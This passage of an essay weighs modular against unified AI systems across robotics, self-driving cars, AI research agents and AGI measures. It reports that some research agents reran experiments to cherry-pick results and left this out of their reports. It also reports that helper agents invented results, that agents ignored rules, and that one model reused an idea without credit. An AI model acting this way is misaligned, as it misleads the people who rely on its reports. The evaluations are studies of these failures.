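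A year later, Google researchers combined perception, planning and movement in one model. Understanding Robots describes how they took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could output a gripper's position and rotation as a series of numbers. This became RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). It generalized fairly well, but its largest version had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs were smaller and faster, which made it possible to run a separate planner alongside them again.

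The first Gemini Robotics release, in March 2025, paired a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a reasoning model that roboticists could connect to their own programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that by September 2025 the reasoning model could call digital tools and write detailed, multi-step plans. ER 2 also plans the next step while the robot is still moving, and can coordinate different robots on one job.

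Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor whether it directed a real VLA, a simulated one or a person operating the robot remotely. The test with a human operator mostly measures the planner, because a competent person replaces the movement module. But one company trained both ER 2 and the VLA for robots and built them to work together, rather than assembling the system from finished parts.

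### Car parts in Hungary and Germany

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which keeps the two models and gives each what Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* calls "a specialist role". Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the most notable test, in which Apollo 2 robots worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. The reasoning model tracked the workflow and the VLA controlled the arms and hands. The robots corrected some of their own mistakes and had a 96% success rate in what the company calls a proof of concept.

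This factory work is strong evidence that a planner and a VLA can cooperate on a repetitive job, but weaker evidence that ready-made modules only need connecting. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apollo's maker, Apptronik, as saying that the models improved markedly during a few weeks of further training before they went into production. Google DeepMind had also used another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate thousands of simulated practice runs from recordings of real scenes.

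Whether 96% is good depends on what counts as one success. If it means a single bracket, and errors are independent, all ten brackets in a tray would be right only about 66% of the time before any corrections. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. This trade-off is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same module for everything.

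Results for the previous version, which Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists, show how uneven the movement module was in July:

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 36% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 44% |
| Using a dustpan | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 32% |
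| Picking objects up from the floor | Apollo, simpler hands | 46% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two arms with grippers | 90% |

Version 2.5 succeeded 30–100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. Even if the success rate for screwing in a light bulb doubled from 36%, it would reach only 72%. A better coordinator could make the robot try again, but it couldn't make the robot more dexterous.

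### Language models at the controls

General language models can now also do some of the movement module's job. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model wrote and ran programs to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The firm then tested them in rooms with new layouts and lighting.

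GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models steered around the parcels in a warehouse without moving any. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model successfully moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after the testers had told them it was fragile, so the models couldn't reliably turn that information into a gentle enough movement.

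Better connections can make a large difference without a better model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve, an independent robot tester, in which Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to develop new controls that let Astra adjust the speed of movement and send several commands without waiting for a reply after each. With these, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the savings are large. If coding models can write better connections themselves, joining modules may soon become much easier and cheaper.

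Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, after testing several ways of connecting language models to robots. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they used simple orientation tools or supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

A harder test, Robots' Last Exam, requires models to complete a whole job instead of a short task. It simulates workplaces such as a café, a warehouse and a laboratory, where an early mistake can make every later step impossible. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results, from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared scene, but only 5 of 16 whole jobs, even with grippers that could float freely. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 jobs when they had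 to control a simulated robot with a body and two arms. Controlling a body was evidently much of the difficulty, although keeping a long job on track was hard even without one.

### Joined models against single ones

Language models and VLAs have nearly opposite weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked above every specialized robot model on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialized models were more precise but couldn't handle changes in what a task meant. Astra came first partly because many of the tasks suited it.

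The complementary strengths of general and specialized models are a good reason to join them, but they may not last. In Anthropic's July tests, the best general model completed 5.5% of a standard set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 86% for a specialized VLA. Understanding Robots reports that two months later, Astra succeeded in 95% of Robocurve's attempts to place a block in a bowl, where Claude Fable 5 had succeeded in 5%. The difference in speed is more persistent. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to do a similar task that a specialized model finished in seven seconds.

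Han Fengtao, who runs the Chinese startup Spirit AI, says in *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (People's Daily, 2026) that combining perception, reasoning and action in one network reduces the errors of modular designs. Spirit AI's model completed 50.33% of attempts on a test with real robots, and outscored Physical Intelligence's π0.5. But π0.5 is also a vision-language-action model that combines perception and action, so the result doesn't show that a single network outperforms separate models joined together.

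In 2025 Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues at Physical Intelligence built Hi Robot, which places a small planning model above a vision-language-action model (VLA) for jobs such as making sandwiches and clearing tables. It did better than a VLA without a planner. When they kept the same VLA but replaced the planner with GPT-4o, a much larger model with no training on robot data, the system followed people's instructions considerably less accurately. GPT-4o often lost track of the physical situation and misidentified objects.

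For π0.5, the company trained one network to first name the next step and then produce the movement. In tests on household chores, this worked best, and using GPT-4 as a separate planner worked worst. The same network did almost as well when it skipped naming the step, provided its training had included examples of steps. Having two levels therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from training on both steps and movements, not from running a separate coordinator. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and today's would probably plan much better, but the results are still direct evidence against simply attaching a capable reasoning module to a capable movement module.

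### What self-driving cars lose at the boundaries

Developers of self-driving cars have argued about the same choice for longer. In the traditional design, a perception module turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses a path that avoids them. A human driver will slow down if a cyclist glances over one shoulder before pulling out, but a planner that receives only "bicycle, 20 metres ahead, 15 km/h" can't respond to the glance.

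A failure to use perception data in prediction contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed that she was crossing. The safety driver, who should have intervened, wasn't watching the road.

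End-to-end training uses mistakes in the final driving to correct every earlier stage. Tesla adopted this approach for city streets in 2024, replacing much of its hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, explained in 2025 that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define. A car should respond differently to birds that seem about to cross the road than to birds just standing on it, but engineers can't list in advance every such distinction the perception model should report.

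Developers still keep some boundaries between models because a list of objects is easy to inspect. Engineers can check whether a car detected a pedestrian, replay the scene with the pedestrian moved, or add a rule that blocks any path through an occupied space. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described a compromise in which components exchange rich learned signals and can be trained together end to end, but the system also produces explicit objects and road features for checking and simulation. Nvidia likewise runs a conventional safety system alongside the end-to-end driving model it developed for Mercedes-Benz.

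Published comparisons suggest that this middle course is sensible. In 2023 Yihan Hu and colleagues introduced UniAD, a driving network, and trained its perception, prediction and planning stages together. Including the perception and prediction stages cut its collision rate by more than 40% compared with training the planner alone. In 2024 Xinshuo Weng and colleagues at Nvidia ran similar stages side by side and found that they could switch off the perception and prediction outputs while driving. Planning stayed just as good, and the system ran nearly three times as fast. Dividing the problem into stages had helped the network learn, but the finished network didn't need to pass its information through them.

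These results depend heavily on how researchers measure driving. UniAD's collision rate came from comparing its planned paths with recorded traffic, which can't react to the car. Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network could score about as well on such a test without camera images, using mainly the car's own recent movements. When other researchers tested UniAD in a driving simulator in 2024, it completed about 16% of the routes. Daniel Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that a planner built on simple rules beat the learned planners of the time in a simulation that supplied accurate lists of objects. This result supports modular planning only if perception is nearly perfect, and learned planners have improved since.

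Road crash records can't settle the matter either. Waymo and Tesla use different sensors, maps and training data, and operate in different conditions, so a difference in safety could come from any of these. No published road test has changed only the boundaries between modules.

How a car's software is divided also affects how people set its driving standards. In a modular car, engineers can specify how much weight the planner should give to comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles. An end-to-end network learns much of this balance from recordings of human drivers, so people still supply it, but less explicitly. In both designs, the passenger chooses the destination. The robots didn't set their own goals either. Mercedes-Benz's production schedule fixed the order of the brackets, and Artificial Analysis chose the ten tasks. A model by the startup Generalist came closest to showing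 initiative. It had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, and it removed the paper without being told to. Removing the paper was a useful subgoal, but a person had set the main goal.

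## AI agents given open-ended research

Today's robots are weakest at movement, so their failures are poor evidence about whether an AI system can choose sensible goals. Research in mathematics and computer science avoids this problem because it needs no body. Carrying out a goal is also different from choosing a good one, and people can leave an agent more or less of that choice. They can give it an exact problem, a score to improve, a question, or only a broad topic. During 2026, agents solved one of the most famous exact problems in mathematics, but they did much worse when they had to decide what would count as a good answer.

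### Famous problems that people picked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

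The effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different versions of each problem to different groups. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

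The researchers had also included some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers now considered Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

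The agents working on Navier–Stokes are impressive evidence that a very large team can work on one problem. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message. They evidently spent most of their effort working separately and relatively little communicating, so the problem may have been nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, for long stretches.

The coordination's contribution is much harder to judge. OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent on the same budget, and it switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. People also did some of the coordinator's most important work. They noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, reassigned the agents, and decided when the groups should share what they knew. Quanta Magazine says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

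Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that such problems had become solvable. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to Scientific American, they had used language models to develop an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and had shown in August that the Euler equations can break down. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before it was released. OpenAI's own Euler proof covers a different case, in which there is no outside force.

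People also chose the approach in that collaboration. Buckmaster had taken it up about a year earlier, and the two mathematicians used Anthropic's models to work through the possibilities. Buckmaster says progress was slow until 15 August, when they found their Euler proof. They then checked the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs are strong evidence that existing systems can reason well enough for a general AI, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about choosing goals. People had picked both problems, and each had an exact statement, so the agents never had to judge whether an answer was worth having. The agents still had to choose subgoals, such as which lemma to try next, and Lean could eventually check whether the whole argument worked.

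### A score to improve

Most tests of AI research give agents a number to improve and leave the method to them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat experts at this, including an experiment by the company Prime Intellect on training a small language model faster. In a later round, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access to see whether they would come up with more ideas of their own. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

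The research group Epoch AI tested for new methods directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it asked agents to invent a way of training language models and compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Their score was the share of the human improvement that they matched:

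share = (agent's result − existing method's result) / (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training considerably slower, and part of the gain came from outside the task's scope. Comparing results after similar training times and counting only the gain within scope reduced its share to 15%. That small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

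When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the true average, so the method will appear to work. Both models' notes showed that they recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

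Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so the test mostly measured how well they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 also began to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, and the change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result.

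Fable 5.1 had the right method but abandoned it, so supplying a good idea did not solve the problem. This counts against the view that a goal generator would be enough. However, the test covers only one invention, and an agent might find a different one easier to discover or rebuild.

### Six days to answer an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents even less. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The people who had spent months on the same questions graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

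One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. Suppose such a model is given examples from one hospital and then used at another. Its accuracy may hold if the new patients are older, but it would drop if the same symptoms pointed to different illnesses. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy drops, without knowing the right answers for the new patients.

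Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits, its own computer and full web access. Each could also delegate work to other agents, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. The agents had five days, but the experimenters gave them a sixth after both submitted drafts that their own reviewers had rated "Weak Reject". People also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing, but they gave no advice about the research questions.

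The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing machines, but most colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents also delegated well. Their helpers invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case before the final draft.

The original authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on hospital-style data 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impossible to follow. But they thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches. The personality paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, and its reviewer was interested in a minor finding that training a model to write in the style of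 a harmful one did not make it behave harmfully more widely.

The agents' trouble began when they tested their ideas. They started with the most ambitious one, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. If a quick test revealed a sound idea's benefit only 30% of the time, an agent that gave up after one failed test would discard 70% of its sound ideas. The agent studying personality had set aside 42 hours to explore several methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then kept the same direction for the remaining 110.

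Kirgis and colleagues trace the results to five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered serious criticism by adding caveats and making smaller claims |
| Failure to back out of dead ends | Reran and adjusted experiments, but never restarted the project |
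| Poor sense of time and money | Stopped with most of the budget unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about exploration and outside reviews |

These failures combined in the paper on hospital-style data. After the early detectors failed, the agent argued that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't rule out every other method. The agent's own reviewing assistant had pointed out the same weakness, but the agent qualified the claim instead of looking for a better method. The experimenters had required a paper and offered no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the agent to present a negative result as a discovery.

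Across 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing assistants never recommended accepting either paper. They found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both about equal weight. When an outside reviewing tool was more generous than the others, both agents cited its opinion in their final reports. It is also unclear how good the stricter reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection and an assistant that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

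The agents also had plenty of money left, having spent $1,130 and $1,235 according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about time from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

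To see whether a different model and scaffold would do better, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about hospital-style data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at a setting that coordinates several agents. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review. The agent found and used a dataset with real-world changes, a clear improvement. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left for the paper when it began larger tests. The result again lacked a novel contribution.

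The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI improving itself will soon lead to runaway progress. This view could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were low and the agents' own reviewers had also recommended rejection. Bias could more easily have affected how the team sorted the failures by cause.

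### Systems that choose their own topic

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers and described in *Nature* in 2026, chooses its own research question within a broad field. It proposes an idea, checks it against existing papers and writes the code for an experiment. It then tries many variations, continues from the most promising ones and writes up the results.

In 2025 its developers asked it to write papers on the theme of a workshop about unexpected failures in deep learning. They picked three to submit, with the organisers' agreement, and reviewers didn't know which submissions came from an AI. Kirgis and colleagues note that one scored above the acceptance threshold and that the developers withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. The withdrawn paper reported that a training method intended to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked.

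This was a real achievement for a system that had chosen the question and done the experiments itself, but the standard was fairly low. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. If three ordinary submissions each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

One success in three therefore does not show that the system chose better topics than the people who submitted papers. The developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. They also chose which papers to send, so people still helped decide what was worth pursuing. And because the workshop was about failures, a failed experiment could be the result, which suits a system that abandons ambitious ideas.

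Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025 when the main ACL conference on language research accepted its paper. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Even for human work, acceptance depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

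### What researchers at OpenAI hand over

AI companies offer a larger sample of research tasks, though it comes from their own records and people choose what to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary a great deal by type of work, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more of OpenAI's figures:

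| Type of task | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Some of the lowest rates are for engineering, which the agents in the shadow evaluations handled without trouble, so these figures don't fit a simple division between good engineering and bad judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Writing code for a company's own large systems is probably harder than setting up a self-contained experiment, because the code has to work with everything already there. The improvement since March may be partly due to researchers learning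 which tasks to delegate.

None of these categories measures whether an agent can choose a research direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August, and that people continued to set the priorities. The researchers thought they were better than the agents at picking ideas worth testing, but low use doesn't show that the agents would have planned badly.

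That advantage may be shrinking. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers who handled pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with all the main ideas.

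According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in work between major shifts in approach. But that percentage doesn't measure how important each decision was. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort in September, people made very few of the decisions, but one of those was to move the agents to the problem that the agents then solved.

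### Goal choice, judgement or persistence

The agents in the shadow evaluations started with good goals, since experts had begun with similar ideas. They chose badly later, after their first experiments had failed, so a lack of initial ideas is unlikely to have been the problem. Fable 5.1's experience with SDPO supports the same conclusion, because it began with a method that was known to work.

Lack of persistence explains more of what happened. Agents dropped ideas after one weak test and stopped with money left. In the Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, many groups worked in parallel, so one group could give up on an approach without ending the search. But working longer is of little use to an agent that runs the wrong experiments. The loop that kept GPT-5.6 Sol working until its money ran out didn't produce a good paper, and the agents that kept revising mostly added caveats.

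Poor judgement of results seems the most likely common cause. An agent has to tell whether a disappointing experiment means the idea is wrong, the test was too small or the code has a fault. If it misjudges this, it will persist with bad ideas, abandon good ones and choose its next goal based on a false belief about the last one. This would also help to explain the success in mathematics, where people stepped in to judge which results were promising and a program can check a finished proof, while experiments in AI seldom give such a clear answer.

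However, the comparison with mathematics is far from exact, because the Navier–Stokes agents used a stronger model and vastly more computing. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million, roughly 2,000 times the model budget of each agent in the shadow evaluations. Nobody has published the result of giving an open-ended question to a team of that size.

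The people who ran the shadow evaluations disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief. Technical faults may also have contributed. The scaffold had to reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working context. This loss could explain some of the forgotten instructions, although the agent with fewer resets did not produce a much better paper.

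Two questions and three main runs are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If they were right, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even three failures in three independent attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success rate as high as

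1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

The records of what the agents did are more informative than the number of rejections because each run involved many decisions. Similar mistakes appeared with two models from different companies and two different scaffolds, which is modest evidence that changing the coordinator would not be enough. Companies have since replaced those models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and that none of the six tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

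A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Some agents would start with an expert's idea, others would have an expert interpret each result, and others would have to keep working until the deadline. Epoch AI has tried something like the first condition, and the loop around GPT-5.6 Sol resembled the third. If expert interpretation alone turned rejected papers into good ones, the agents would need better judgement more than a new source of goals.

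## What else is missing and how soon it may come

The failed research projects suggest that agents lack judgement, but research doesn't use every ability a general AI would need. A broader approach is to list people's mental abilities and test a machine on each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this using a list from human intelligence testing. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

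### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and scored each out of 10, for a maximum total of 100.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
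| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
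| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two spoken words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories are the most striking result, because people find the tests easy. GPT-5 could work with a long text in front of it but kept nothing from one session to the next, so it could not recall the ending of a draft novel it had read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of covering a weakness with a strength. For instance, an assistant could reread a year of emails before every answer, but that would be slow and expensive, and rereading fails on jobs that build on weeks of experience.

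Neither a goal generator nor a task coordinator would raise these scores much. The test awards one point for planning, which GPT-5 already had, and none for choosing what to pursue. A coordinator could gain a few points by sending pictures and sounds to specialised models, but it couldn't retrieve a memory that no module had stored. But this is only limited evidence against needing a goal generator, because the test supplies every task and so doesn't measure how well a system chooses its own.

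The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer evidence has to come from other tests.

### How much a zero should count

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no lasting memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this with a different kind of average:

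M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and lowering p gives the weakest abilities more influence. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when p is 1, 30 as p approaches 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 drops from 58% (slightly different from its total in the table) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

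The 24% looks more precise than it is. A score of exactly zero would make the result zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With that replacement, GPT-5 scores 16% at p = 0. If its memory score were 0.1% instead, it would score about 31%, although nobody would notice the difference in its memory. The underlying criticism is still sound, because a system that forgets every customer can't make up for it by being excellent at mathematics.

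Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and suggests giving more weight to abilities that matter more to intelligence as a whole. In one illustrative set of weights, reasoning counts for 14%, storing memories for 7% and speed for 6%. These weights would raise GPT-5's score to about 64%, even though Reynolds considers lasting memory essential. They are based largely on how closely each ability is related to general intelligence among people. Nearly everyone who takes such tests can form memories, so we can learn little from these relationships about a mind that can't.

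Reynolds's other, more useful proposal is to repeat tests after a delay and without outside aids, to find out whether the model retains what testers taught it and makes fewer errors with each attempt. Most tests measure a model only once, so they would miss the unreliability of a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. Written notes can provide some of this, as Eko's files did on the island, but a note is useful only if the system works out everything that follows from it.

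*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* describes a general weakness in models, which can look up or edit a fact but often fail to revise related beliefs consistently. Many also have trouble changing a conclusion when new evidence arrives. For example, if a shop's bakery closes, the shop has to change its morning deliveries, breakfast menu and cost estimates. A system could store "the bakery has closed" and still plan next week's breakfasts around the bakery's rolls.

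A coordinator could decide which notes to save, and a goal generator could choose what to practise, but neither would turn practice into skill. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting a small set of added weights as the model gains experience. This module would fit well into a modular system, but it would be a third addition, and it would change how an existing module behaves.

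### Learning something new from little experience

In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) argues that AI needs far too much practice. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, learned the strategy game StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top level. MuZero, another DeepMind system, learned 57 Atari games but couldn't have played a 58th without more training.

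Results on one test have seriously weakened this argument. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

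Astra did this without a separate goal generator. Part of the challenge was to discover each game's goal, which the designers had already fixed. Choosing a direction for a business is harder because there may be several good answers and nobody has fixed one in advance. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the real world, and does not call Astra AGI.

The scaffold made a surprisingly large difference. In the standard version, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The version that scored 99.9% also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, while the standard version scored 54.8% at the same effort setting. This is strong evidence for Goertzel's worry about information that stays inside a module. Astra did much worse when it had to rely on notes, even though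 it was writing them only to itself. Two different models that exchange notes could easily lose at least as much.

For simple, self-contained games, the gap in learning from little experience has largely closed, and neither of the two proposed additions was responsible.

### Reliability over long jobs

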